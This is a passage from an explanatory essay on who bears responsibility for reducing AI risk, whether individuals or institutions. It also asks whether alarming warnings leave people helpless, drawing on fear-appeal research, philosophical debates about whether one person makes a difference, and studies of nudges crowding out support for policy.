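# Individual and Collective Responsibility for AI Risk, and Whether Alarm Makes People Feel Helpless

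## What is in dispute, and what do the terms mean?

People disagree about who should act to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who warn about those dangers ask individuals to change how they use the technology, turn down certain jobs, give money, vote or march. Others hold that only laws, and agreements between companies and between states, can make a real difference. A related debate, much older than AI, is about whether frightening warnings move people to act or leave them resigned. The gravest danger at issue is *existential risk*, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future, although much everyday worry about AI is about jobs, privacy and schoolwork.

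Both debates appear in a short CBS News report, *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (September 2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, told CBS that AI "will be smart enough to kill us". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said something bad was very likely to happen if developers built the technology in the wrong way. Two therapists, Jenny and Justin Matthews, said that more of their clients were anxious about AI. They advised people to watch how much AI news they take in, to avoid looking things up out of fear, and to put their time and energy into what they can control until there is "more concrete, undeniable information". The report also included an exercise for people with a tight chest, which was to name five things you can see, four you can feel, and so on down to one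 you can taste.

The advice is ordinary and probably sound as help for distress. The therapists' tips in *The anxiety of war*, published in March 2026 by BACP, the British professional body for counsellors, also begin with rationing the news, after a reminder that global events are beyond our control. But rationing the news makes neither a war nor an AI catastrophe less likely. Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness* made that complaint in 2025 about a psychologist who advised anxious people to approach AI slowly instead of avoiding it. It called her approach "passive" and said it did nothing to hold back the technology. This is a little unfair, because her job is to help the client in front of her, and the article's own last suggestion, to get off the computer and touch grass, does nothing to hold back the technology either.

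The CBS report therefore raises two questions for a reader. The first is whose job it is to reduce the danger, a question of ethics and politics that she would face even if she felt no fear. The second is how the warning has affected her, a question of psychology that experiments can in principle answer. Both questions bear on the therapists' phrase about what you can control. An ordinary citizen who can do nothing about AI loses nothing by following the advice to turn off the news, but if she can do something, that advice may steer her away from it.

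### Who acts, and by what means

*Individual action* means what one person does as a user, worker, voter, donor or campaigner, alone or as part of a group. Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy, gives a very small example: you may be unable to stop businesses from using AI, but you don't have to be a customer of the ones that do. A *structural solution* is a change in laws, institutions, markets or agreements that alters what everyone can or must do. One example is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders promised after Coxon's resignation. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), it would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

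An individual action can aim at a structural solution, as when someone writes a letter to a senator in favour of Sanders's bill. So a person who says "we need laws, not lifestyle changes" has rejected the boycott but not necessarily the letter.

*Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to help bring about a good outcome, as distinct from blame for something that has already happened. A nurse who has never worked on AI bears no blame for the danger it poses, but she might still have a duty to help reduce it.

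### What alarm is, and what it can do to people

*Alarm* here means messages that stress how severe or near a danger is, whether or not they are accurate. A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat to the audience, with or without advice on what to do. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, the communication researcher Kim Witte (1995) says a typical fear appeal has two parts, one on the threat and one on a recommended response, and adds that warnings about risks often lack the second. The CBS report advised readers on how to deal with fear, but not on what to do about AI.

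*Perceived threat*, in Witte's account, combines how severe a person thinks a danger is and how exposed she feels to it. *Self-efficacy* is her belief that she can carry out the recommended action, and *response efficacy* is her belief that the action would reduce the danger. These two beliefs usually go together in Witte's example of sunscreen and skin cancer, but with AI a person can easily hold the first without the second. Almost anyone can write to a senator, but many doubt that it would change anything. *Collective efficacy* is the belief that a group acting together can reach its goal. A person can believe this strongly and still think the group would do just as well without her, so researchers on protest also use the term *participatory efficacy* for the belief that one's own participation will contribute to the group's success.

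Writers do not always distinguish self-efficacy from response efficacy. *To strike or not to strike?*, a study of school climate strikes in Switzerland, cites interviews with people who joined the 2014 People's Climate March in New York, some of whom doubted that they personally could reduce climate change. The study classifies this doubt as low self-efficacy. Under the definitions above, it is low response efficacy, since people on a march can hardly doubt that they are able to march. The example also shows that people can doubt their own power to reduce climate change and still take part.

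Four further words describe what may happen to someone who has heard a warning.

*Anxiety* is worry about something that has not happened yet. One student told CBS that AI brings him "a lot of anxiety" because society relies on it so much. Bindu Sivasankaran Nair, a consultant, pointed out in the Hindustan Times in October 2026 that "AI anxiety" has no agreed definition, and she applied the term to unease about livelihoods as much as to fear of losing control of machines. Survey figures on AI worries therefore call for some caution. CBS quoted a rise from 29% to 55% since 2022 in the share of young adults more concerned than excited about AI, but that share may include both people who fear for their first job and people who fear extinction.

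*Helplessness* is the feeling that one's own actions would not change the outcome. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, quoted in The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, compares distress over AI with depression over climate change. She says people feel that things are "deeply amiss" but may also feel that action is "futile".

*Fatalism* is the belief that the outcome is settled whatever anyone does. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that Coxon ended his posts by asking researchers at AI companies whether they would stay quiet because progress feels inevitable. These researchers have more influence over AI than nearly anyone else alive, and one who stayed quiet for that reason would leave it unused.

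*Defensive avoidance* means reducing fear by ignoring, denying or dismissing a message instead of dealing with the danger. Witte's example is someone who says, "I'm just not going to think about skin cancer, it scares me too much".

These states can occur separately. Someone who believes that a treaty would prevent catastrophe, but that nothing she does will bring one closer, feels helpless but is not a fatalist. An engineer who is certain that AI will turn out well whatever anybody does is a cheerful fatalist. Anxious people can still act. In *Navigating news anxiety while staying informed*, written for fellow students at Stanford University, Ryan Esquivel recommends joining a group, volunteering or donating, partly because doing so can make people feel less helpless. A calm person may be resigned, or may never have felt threatened. In 1988 two US government health and environment offices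 announced that 80 million households should test for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but hardly anyone responded. Witte's explanation is that people underrated the danger and thought their own homes safer than average, so they were unafraid rather than paralysed by fear. When people do nothing after a warning about AI, their inaction alone does not show whether they feel helpless, believe the outcome is fixed, or never felt threatened.

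Visible behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. A person who silences news alerts may be avoiding the subject, or she may be trying to stay calm for a campaign meeting. Protest is harder still, because two bodies of research classify it in opposite ways. Witte separates *danger control*, in which people try to reduce the threat, from *fear control*, in which they try to reduce their fear. She lists "angry protests" by people living beside a nuclear reactor under fear control, along with denial. The social psychologist Bert Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, treats anger as one of the things that turn willingness into political participation. In a study of migrants that he and his colleagues published in 2008, people who felt more able to have an effect were angrier and less afraid, and anger went with taking part while fear worked against it. Witte's scheme suits skin cancer,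 because sunscreen protects people from the sun and protest does not. But where the remedy is a law, a protest can be a direct attempt to reduce the danger, and it makes more sense to count it as action.

### From concern to action

Studies of warnings measure very different things and often report them all as "effects". It helps to place the outcomes on a ladder:

1. Concern: a person thinks that AI is dangerous, or worries about it.
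2. Policy support: she says, when asked, that she favours some measure, such as a pause in development.
3. Stated willingness to act: she says that she would sign, write, donate or march.
4. Action: she does it.

*Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. It can be high or low on any of the lower rungs. A voter may favour a pause whenever a pollster asks and never think about it otherwise.

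Confusing intentions with actions is common enough to have caused a dispute among climate researchers. In *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) criticised an online study of nearly 8,000 people. The study's title said that behavioural interventions "motivate action", but participants had reported what they intended to share or do, and nobody had recorded whether they did it.

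The gap between the third rung (intending to act) and the fourth (acting) is large even where acting is easy. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* cites meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) indicating that roughly half of the people who intend to do something for their health, such as attending a cancer screening, fail to do it. A study of swine-flu vaccination in Hong Kong, *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, cites a review of 47 experiments in which medium-to-large changes in intention produced only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. These results are mostly about habits and health, and a person who goes for a screening gets the benefit herself. There is no obvious reason to expect people to follow through more reliably on a promise to campaign about AI,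 where the benefit, if any, goes to everyone. Vague promises are a further problem. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* distinguishes intending a goal ("get fit") from intending a behaviour (exercise five times a week), and "I would do something about AI" is a goal.

A message can increase concern without increasing support, or support without willingness to act, because each step depends on something the message may not have addressed. Support depends on a person's view of the remedy. Someone can accept all of Coxon's warning and still oppose an American pause because she expects Chinese companies to carry on. People's willingness to act depends on what acting would demand of them and what they expect others to do. A law that makes AI safer protects people whether or not they campaigned for it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call the *free-rider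 problem*. Klandermans explains that expectations about others make this worse, because people who expect a poor turnout stay away and so produce one. *A novel momentum-based intervention sustains real-life participation in a social movement*, a 2026 study of protest, suggests that signs of a growing movement might counter both problems, since they show that others are already taking part and that the effort is making progress. A frightening description of the danger does not show either of these things.

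The last step depends heavily on factors other than the person's own attitudes. Klandermans writes that willing people "do not automatically participate". An organiser has to reach them, and organisers tend to start with people they already know. In *The Mobilization Dropout Race*, Van Laer (2017) gathered data on 2,100 potential and actual participants in a national climate demonstration in Belgium and treated recruitment as a series of stages, with personal networks and motivation playing different roles at different stages. Someone convinced by a video about AI may be willing to act but never do so simply because they know nobody in any campaign.

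The ladder is a simplification. People sometimes skip rungs, as when they join a march mainly out of loyalty to a group. The top rung also covers acts of very different weight. Klandermans cites surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010 in which about a quarter of people had signed a petition, while 6 to 7% had been on a lawful demonstration in the past year. Reaching the top rung doesn't mean that the danger has shrunk, since a petition can gather a million signatures without changing any law.

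### The main positions

People who say that individuals must act start from the fact that institutions act only through individuals. Somebody has to draft the bill, vote for it and press others to do the same, and somebody has to agree to train the next AI system. Coxon appeals to researchers on these grounds. The point about turnout also supports this view, since a widespread belief that individuals count for nothing would help make itself true. It is less clear how far an appeal to a few thousand specialists applies to everyone else.

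Those who say that only institutions can act effectively reply that restraint by one party does not change the race. Coxon's account of Anthropic illustrates this. He says the company understands the risk but races anyway because it believes someone less careful will otherwise get there first. If a leading developer thinks it cannot usefully stop alone, a customer who cancels a subscription can hardly expect to do better, and the remedy has to be a rule that binds all the competitors. Nair takes a similar view of the anxiety, which she says "cannot be left to individuals alone", and she asks governments for regulation, safety standards and social protection. Coxon supports both individual and collective action. He appeals to individual researchers, but he also hopes for agreements between American companies to control the pace, and thinks a temporary ban on making models more capable may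 be necessary.

One view of warnings is that the people who know the danger best should describe it to the public as plainly as they do to one another. Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, the public is judging AI policy on a softened version of the evidence, which would be wrong even if it were better for morale. Sceptics answer that such warnings are exaggerated, and Fortune notes that some think AI companies play up the threat to make their products seem all-powerful. This objection concerns whether the warnings are true and leaves open how a true warning would affect its audience.

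Defenders of the opposing view on warnings can accept that the danger is real and still object that fear without a remedy drives people to avoidance or despair. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that researchers disagree about how well fear appeals work but broadly agree that it helps to tell people how they can face the threat. A campaigner can therefore describe the threat at full strength and add something people can do about it. For skin cancer that is wearing sunscreen, but for AI it is much harder to identify, because the action has to be within an ordinary person's reach and also make some difference to the danger. A campaign that tells frightened people to write to their senator is making a factual claim about what such letters achieve. If that claim is false, writing one does no more to reduce the danger from AI than the breathing space the therapists offered.

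## How much responsibility for AI risk can one person have?

How much a letter to a senator achieves also matters morally, because most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do something they can't do. If ordinary people can do nothing about the danger from AI, they have no duty to reduce it, and if they can do only a little, their duty may be small.

In *The future of AI in our hands?* (2021), the philosopher Persson and the political scientist Hedlund, both at Lund University in Sweden, ask who has forward-looking responsibility for steering AI in a good direction. They draw on climate ethics, where philosophers have long argued about who should cut emissions and who should pay for the damage. Their candidates include companies and states. They doubt that an organisation can be responsible in any deep sense, but the law and everyday speech treat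 organisations as if they can be, and for practical purposes that is enough.

Persson and Hedlund take five principles from the climate debate. Under *effectiveness*, responsibility goes to whoever will achieve most with it. *Equality* can mean sharing responsibility equally, or sharing it in whatever way spreads AI's risks and benefits most equally. *Desert* in climate ethics often means that whoever caused the problem should fix it. Because they are concerned with AI's future, they adapt this so that people who create risks, or the prospect of benefits, take on more responsibility. They define *need* as vulnerability to AI's effects, which might be a reason to give someone more responsibility or to spare her the burden. *Ability* covers knowledge, money, control and political influence.

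They do not go through the parties one by one, but their reasoning implies roughly the following.

| Principle | User | Engineer at an AI company | AI company | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Little when she acts alone | More, since she shapes the product | A great deal | A great deal, especially if rich and powerful |
| Equality | As near an equal share as differences in knowledge and power allow | The same share, in principle, as the user | Should make room for groups it now leaves out | Should reduce the inequalities that keep people from taking part |
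| Desert | Little | More, because her work creates risks and benefits | A great deal, for the same reason | A great deal if it funds or uses AI |
| Need | More if AI threatens her, or less if the aim is to spare her | Depends on how exposed she is, whatever her job | Should steer AI to help the most vulnerable | The same, and should give the vulnerable a say |
| Ability | Limited now, but she can learn | Considerable | Very large | Very large, including the power to make law |

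Effectiveness, desert and ability are all reasons to give more responsibility to companies, states and well-placed individuals. Equality and need are reasons to include everyone else. Here Persson and Hedlund depart from the climate debate, where ethicists often excuse poor countries from cutting emissions because cutting is a burden. Guiding AI is partly a burden too, but it also gives people a say. If we excuse a call-centre worker from responsibility for the technology that may take her job, we may also be shutting her out of decisions about it.

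The principles fit some dangers better than others. Need can distinguish between people only when some are more exposed than others. A warehouse worker is more exposed to AI surveillance than a banker is, but extinction would kill them both. Judging desert requires some view of how large the risks are, yet Persson and Hedlund say that speculating about whether AI will be dangerous is not very fruitful. They also suggest that where everyone agrees on what should happen, being able to help implies, up to a point, a duty to help. People who fear extinction agree on the goal but on little else. If one engineer believes she ought to join the most careful company and another believes she ought to stop all of them, this principle implies that both should act on their beliefs.

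### Does responsibility bring influence with it?

Persson and Hedlund claim that if we hold someone responsible for a matter, we must accept that she has a corresponding influence over it. They imagine an annual meeting that makes an organisation's board responsible for its finances but gives the board no right to decide how to spend money. They call this both immoral and irrational, and it is hard to disagree.

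Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a similar case in AI, the "human in the loop", a person who oversees an AI system's decisions and answers for them. She points out that this person has to understand how the system works, weigh the moral and legal aspects of each decision, and have enough time to do it. A loan officer who had forty seconds per case and could not see why the system had turned anyone down would be responsible for decisions she could not influence, and she would be useful to the bank mainly because she could take the blame.

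In both examples, though, the body that assigns the task can also grant the power that should go with it. The meeting could let the board spend money, and the bank could give the officer an hour. A campaigner who tells a nurse that she is responsible for AI risk cannot give her any influence over AI companies. At most, it follows that either somebody should give the nurse a say or the campaigner should stop telling her she is responsible, and many companies would be content with the second option.

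People can have some duties without being given any authority. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond, for example, ought to wade in. If the nurse has a duty of this sort, it depends on what she can already do. A right to more influence needs a separate argument, perhaps the democratic one that people should have a say in what affects them.

The matching claim is most awkward when applied to the powerful. If a leading AI company has more responsibility than anyone, and responsibility must bring influence, the company seems entitled to even more influence than it has. Persson and Hedlund warn against giving too much responsibility or influence to people who already have plenty. But an AI company's most important duty may be restraint, and it needs no extra power to hold back a dangerous model, because it already decides what to release. The claim is therefore best read as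 a complaint on behalf of people like the loan officer, who have a job to do but lack the means to do it.

### Does one person make any difference?

A more radical view is that an ordinary person has no duty at all, because nothing she does will matter. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, surveyed a range of moral principles and concluded that none obliges an individual to reduce her greenhouse gas emissions. His example is a Sunday drive for fun in a car that burns a lot of petrol. Climate change would be just as bad if the driver stayed at home. He denies that people who regularly waste petrol are obliged to stop, but according to the teaching notes *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (=SA)*, he allows that it is morally better not to waste it, that public condemnation of waste might be justified, and that these people should perhaps feel guilty.

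The argument carries over to someone who pays for a chatbot:

1. A user has a duty to cancel her subscription for the sake of safety only if cancelling would make some difference to safety.
2. The company, and the race it is in, will go on exactly as before if she cancels.
3. So she has no such duty.

Sinnott-Armstrong thought people would do better to press for a change in the law. Yet one letter or one vote seems to make as little difference as one tank of petrol. If having so little effect excuses people from joining a boycott, it seems to excuse them from writing the letter too, and then supporters of structural solutions can't rely on anyone to bring them about.

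Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends *consequentialism*, the view that we should judge acts by their consequences. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most sales have no effect on the order, but every 25th sale prompts the butcher to order another crate. A customer who does not know her place in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected harm of her purchase is one chicken's suffering.

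Kagan also gives the calculation in general form. Suppose that *n* people each perform some act, and that together they produce bad results worth *B* (a negative number) and good results worth *g*. If a single act triggers all the harm, and nobody knows which, the expected value of each act is

(1/*n*)(*B* + *g*/*n*) + ((*n* − 1)/*n*)(*g*/*n*) = *B*/*n* + *g*/*n*

This is negative whenever the harm outweighs the good. Each person almost certainly does no harm, and should still refrain.

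Suppose an AI company adds 100,000 hours of safety testing each time its cancelled subscriptions for the year reach another multiple of 100,000. A user who knows nothing else about the company has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the extra testing by cancelling. Her expected contribution is 1/100,000 × 100,000 hours, or one hour of testing. If an hour of testing is worth more than what she loses by giving up the chatbot, she ought to cancel, even though she will almost certainly achieve nothing.

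Kagan adds that a person's cancellation makes a difference only if the total lands exactly on a threshold. If 230,000 people cancel, the person who was number 200,000 makes no difference, since without her the next in line would have triggered the same review. If exactly 200,000 cancel, every one of them makes a difference, because the second review would not have happened if any of them had stayed. So the user's chance of making a difference is the chance that the year's total is an exact multiple of 100,000. That is still 1 in 100,000, provided that every total is about equally likely.

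### When thresholds are out of reach

That proviso is often false. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, describes a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, each customer has something like a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts. But given Richard's sales record, this month's total will almost certainly come nowhere near 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is practically nil. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have a lot of similar slack, because shops throw meat away and ranchers fill the land they have whatever the price of beef. He says the most important factor is how far the current situation is from the nearest tipping point.

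Suppose we add a record like Richard's to the AI example. The company loses between 20,000 and 30,000 subscribers in a normal year and does nothing until it has lost 100,000. A user who knows this can no longer put her chance of triggering a response at 1 in 100,000. If the real chance of the total landing exactly on the threshold is 1 in 10 billion, her expected contribution drops from an hour of testing to about four hundredths of a second.

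The company may also have no such threshold. The philosopher Julia Nefsky raised this doubt about Kagan's butcher in 2011, in a passage quoted in *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022). She suggested that a factory farm probably produces as much as its space and money allow, and that if one butcher orders less, the distributor may look for another client. An AI company that is short of computing power could likewise sell the capacity a departing user frees up to someone else, or use it to train its next model. It might also respond to lost revenue by cutting its safety staff, and then cancelling would do harm.

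Isaacs and colleagues concede that Kagan's calculation is not valid in general, but they think he was roughly right about chickens. They cite an estimate that a million extra purchases across the United States would lead to about 760,000 extra chickens. The expected effects of the individual purchases add up to that total, so they average 0.76 chickens each. A typical shopper has no reason to think her purchase has much less effect than the others. Another philosopher designed an imaginary sandwich chain whose orders would almost never change, and even there they calculate an effect of roughly 0.08 chickens per chicken bought.

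This reply works well for chicken production, because economists can measure how output follows demand. It is much harder to apply to AI. A company does not supply safety policy in proportion to sales, so there is no reason to assume that the ratio of 760,000 per million also holds for cancellations.

Isaacs and colleagues also note that the chance of triggering a change can be higher than Kagan's figure as well as lower, which is encouraging for campaigners. Suppose a campaign has collected pledges and expects between 90,000 and 110,000 people to cancel, with every total in that range equally likely. A user's chance of triggering the change is then about 1 in 20,000, and her expected contribution is five hours of testing. The same act is worth far more than it would be on its own because other people have brought the total within reach of the threshold.

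*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, adds that if a system has enough slack to keep one person's act from having an effect, the whole group's actions may have no effect either. In that case, the boycott is a bad plan, and what each person should do does not conflict with what they should all do together. Someone thinking of joining a boycott therefore needs to know how many people it needs to succeed and how many are likely to take part. The same goes for the letter. Writing to a senator in a safe seat whose mind is made up resembles the case of Richard and his T-shirts, but writing to an undecided member of the right committee may not.

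Other philosophers think it is a mistake to look for the difference one person makes. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. Superfluous acts don't help, but on her account, roughly, an act is not superfluous as long as the outcome could still fail to happen partly because too few people act. For example, people don't think a march of 50,000 would have failed with 49,999, but those who went still reasonably feel that they helped. Her account is less useful for choosing between causes, because a person could help a hundred of them in Nefsky's sense. To choose, she has to ask how likely each is to succeed and how much her help would add, which again requires much of Kagan's arithmetic.

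### Many hands and social connection

Responsibility is also hard to assign after something has gone wrong, when everyone had a small part in it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision, he argued, that it can be hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for it. He preferred to ask what each official had contributed and whether she had acted in ignorance or under compulsion, and he rejected blaming either whoever is at the top or everybody collectively.

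In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive, sometimes fatal overdoses in the 1980s. The software had bugs, the machine lacked safeguards that earlier models had, and the manufacturer was slow to believe hospitals' reports. No single person's mistake explains the deaths. An AI system involves even more people: those who label its data, the engineers who train it, the testers who had a week to examine it, the executive who chose the release date, and the customers who connected it to their email.

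A company can ease the problem by naming in advance the person who must approve each release, as long as that person has the power to refuse. This does not help when the danger comes from a race between companies, where each may have a defensible reason for its own decision even though the decisions together are reckless.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her *social connection model* for situations of that kind. Her example, as Buddeberg recounts it, was the sweatshop. What Young called the liability model looks for the party whose wrongdoing caused the workers' misery, but everyone has an excuse. The shopper says he didn't know, the manager says he was following orders, and the factory owner says he would go under if he paid more. A poor country's government says it cannot survive on the world market otherwise. Some of these excuses are partly true. Young proposed keeping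 the liability model and adding another, in which everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust process shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, whether or not they are at fault. That includes the exploited workers, who know the conditions best and have the strongest motive to change them.

In the 2006 article that sets out the model, Young says people's shares of responsibility are unequal and depend on their power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Power and interest resemble Persson and Hedlund's ability and need. Collective ability has no real counterpart on their list, and for AI it may be the most useful of the four. A teacher in a union can get a thousand colleagues to write about AI far more easily than a freelance translator can, even if the translator feels more strongly about it. Young also held that people can meet this kind of responsibility only by acting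 together. On her model, the chatbot user is responsible because she takes part in the process, whether or not she can show that her subscription changed anything. But her responsibility is to contribute to a joint effort, so it still matters whether that effort could work.

Martha Nussbaum objected that Young was too reluctant to blame. If someone has a responsibility to act and keeps ignoring it, she is surely at fault eventually. The objection seems right, and Persson and Hedlund agree that forward-looking responsibility easily turns into blame for those who fail to meet it. But it would be harsh to blame a user who has never heard of any effort she could join.

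Buddeberg applies Young's model to AI, starting with the workers in East Africa and South-East Asia who label data for low pay on very short contracts. She notes two differences from the clothing trade: few users know how much human labour goes into AI, because the companies hide it, and AI is much harder to avoid than cheap T-shirts. Both weaken the case for relying on consumers, but not the case for political pressure. She also argues that the duty to fight injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success, since resistance at least keeps the issue alive. This is plausible for low wages, where campaigners who lose can try again, but less convincing for extinction, because nobody could try again after failing to prevent it.

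Jude Browne's *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* applies Young's ideas to AI and to reproductive technologies such as egg freezing and gene editing. Browne distinguishes harms that can be traced to a party at fault, whom the law can hold liable, from structural harms that cannot be traced to anyone. She recognises that the two are often entangled. A hiring program that rejects women, for example, might involve both a careless developer and decades of hiring records for which no one person is to blame. She calls the political responsibility of individuals "imperfect", a term philosophers use for duties such as charity, which leave a person some freedom over when and how to fulfil them.

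Browne differs from Young most over who should do the work. Young looked mainly to organised public pressure, such as the campaign against sweatshops, and did not think changing the law would be enough. Browne relies more on the state's power to coordinate, particularly through public bodies that include ordinary citizens. Her models include Britain's fertility regulator and the citizens' assembly that considered Ireland's abortion ban. Such a body would give its lay members influence along with responsibility, as Persson and Hedlund require. But only a few citizens can sit on one, and a British body has little power over a company in California or Beijing. Somebody also has to persuade a government to set one up, so part of the work still falls to the campaigners Young had in mind.

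### "If I refuse to build it, someone else will"

An engineer at an AI company cannot easily claim that her work has no effect, since the company pays her a large salary for it. She usually argues instead that somebody else would do the same work if she left. Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, a chemist with a family and no job, gets an offer from a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. He hates the idea, but if he declines, the post will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously. On a simple count of consequences, George should accept. Williams thought this count wrongly left out George's relation to his own actions and to what he stands for.

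Even judged by consequences alone, the defence is weaker than it sounds, because replacement is rarely complete. When some shoppers buy more chicken, the price rises and others buy less, but this cancels only about a quarter of the effect. That number shouldn't be used for engineers, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose an engineer refuses to do the work, and her replacement arrives after three months and is nine-tenths as good. In the first year the company gets nine months of work at 90%, or 67.5% of what she would have done, so it loses nearly a third of her year's work. The replacement also leaves a gap wherever he came from, and she is free to do something more useful.

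Some workers are much easier to replace than others. Buddeberg reports that companies can move data labelling almost anywhere in the world because it needs so little equipment. A researcher who is one of a few dozen people with a particular skill is much harder to replace. The defence that someone else would do the job anyway is therefore stronger for badly paid workers, whom few people would blame, than for the specialists most likely to use it. Labellers would be harder to replace if they could stop work together, which is why the study of AI labour that Buddeberg draws on recommends international unions.

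Replaceability also weakens the case for joining an AI company to make it safer. If another candidate would have filled the post, a careful engineer adds only the difference between herself and that candidate. She has to apply this reasoning to both the harm and the good her work might do. It also applies to companies that say someone less careful would otherwise get there first, as Coxon reported of Anthropic. This justifies racing only if the rival really is less careful and would probably arrive at about the same time even if the company stayed out. But a new competitor can make the others hurry, so the rival might have taken longer if the company had not entered the race.

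Some philosophers would object to the defence even if replacement were instant and perfect. A hired killer is not excused because his client would otherwise have hired someone else. Katz argues that a shopper's purchase can contribute causally to a wrong even when there are enough other causes that the wrong would have happened anyway. If so, the same holds more clearly for an engineer, whose contribution is larger and easier to trace. Her replaceability affects how much her refusal would achieve more than it affects how complicit she is.

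The replaceability argument can hold for each engineer but fail for the group. Suppose a hundred engineers all stay on a project because each believes the other ninety-nine would carry on. Each may be right about what the others intend, but the company may still be unable to replace all hundred at once. If it could replace them, or if a foreign rival would take its place, their refusal would achieve little, and only a rule that binds every competitor would work. Otherwise, they could stop the project by agreeing to refuse together. For example, each could pledge to refuse if sixty others make the same pledge, so that nobody gives up a job for nothing. An engineer who relies on the replaceability argument should at least have asked her colleagues whether they would sign such a pledge.

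## Does urging individuals to act weaken support for structural solutions?

Some behavioural scientists think that urging individuals to act can do harm, because people who believe they can fix a problem by changing their own habits may stop asking governments to fix it. If so, a campaign for responsible AI use could reduce support for AI legislation.

In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) argue that urging individuals to act can weaken support for structural solutions in public policy generally. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and George Loewenstein, an economist, are criticising their own past work. For about two decades they looked for ways to help individuals lose weight, save more and use less energy. They came to think this work had small effects and may have drawn attention away from policies with large ones.

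They compare society to a game. An *i-frame* (individual) policy helps the players do better under the existing rules, and an *s-frame* (system) policy changes the rules. An electricity bill that shows a household how much its neighbours use is an i-frame measure, while a carbon tax is an s-frame measure. The label can depend on whose choices we look at. A ban on displaying cigarettes in shops is only a *nudge* for smokers, which means it changes how their options are presented without removing any. But it changes the rules for shopkeepers, who have to obey it.

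Chater and Loewenstein support individuals campaigning for s-frame policies, which are structural solutions, and they want behavioural science to inform the movements that press for reform. Their argument counts against asking people to cut down on chatbots, but not against asking them to write to a senator.

They give several reasons to expect private measures to crowd out public ones. People tend to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so the more they blame individuals, the less they blame the system. Acting may also relieve fear. American farmers who had adapted their methods to climate change were less supportive of government climate policy, and the psychologist Elke Weber suggested that doing one thing about a danger makes other measures seem less important. If so, someone frightened by a warning about AI might cancel her chatbot subscription, feel better and lose interest in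 AI legislation.

This matters more because the private measures do not work well. Chater and Loewenstein cite an analysis of 126 trials by two American "nudge units", covering 23 million people, in which the average effect was 1.4%. Nudges reported in academic journals had averaged 8.7%, mostly because journals are more likely to publish successes. Even a nudge that works can achieve little. When Swiss power companies put customers on a greener tariff by default, over 85% of individual customers stayed on it for years. But moving a customer to the tariff does not immediately produce more green electricity, because the company has to supply her from what already exists, which leaves less for everyone else.

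### BP and the carbon footprint

Chater and Loewenstein also accuse companies of exploiting this by telling the public that a problem is one of personal responsibility while lobbying to influence regulation. Food companies stress exercise, for example, and companies that produce plastic waste pay for campaigns against litter.

The standard example is BP's "Beyond Petroleum" campaign, a large advertising campaign that the oil company began in the early 2000s. It told people to go on a "low carbon diet" and offered them a calculator for their carbon footprint, the greenhouse gas emissions from their way of life. Nearly 300,000 people completed the calculator in 2004. The Webby Awards' *BP Carbon Footprint Calculator* (2007) lists an advertising agency, Ogilvy and Mather Chicago, as the entrant, in a category for lifestyle sites. "Carbon footprint" was Oxford's UK word of the year in 2007, according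 to WBUR's *How Big Oil helped push the idea of a carbon footprint* (2023).

BP promoted the carbon footprint to a mass audience, and some people go further and claim that BP invented it. OpenMind's *Deconstructing the Carbon Footprint* credits the concept to the academics William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel. The origin of the phrase is harder to settle. Science Norway quotes a researcher who says that BP was the first to introduce the term, but whether it was matters little here.

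BP's motive has to be inferred. In Mashable's article *The carbon footprint sham*, Benjamin Franta, who researches law and the history of science, calls BP's promotion of the carbon footprint "one of the most successful, deceptive PR campaigns maybe ever". The climate scientist Michael Mann, on whom Chater and Loewenstein rely, says that BP and its allies spent years supporting sceptics and discrediting climate scientists, then changed tactics when this became hard to defend. That history makes an innocent explanation less likely.

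Chater and Loewenstein say that the campaign "succeeded spectacularly", but their evidence is that campaigners, media organisations and government agencies went on to make their own footprint calculators. This doesn't show that the campaign weakened support for structural solutions, because a person could calculate her footprint, be appalled by it, and vote for a carbon tax. Researchers have to measure support for the tax to find out whether such people are common.

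### The carbon-tax experiments

In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, who had popularised nudges, remarked that the only reference given for this worry was an opinion piece by Loewenstein and a colleague. According to *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, a blog post by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein, two of the three read Thaler's remark and were puzzled that nobody had tested the idea. The three then designed a test and published six experiments in 2019.

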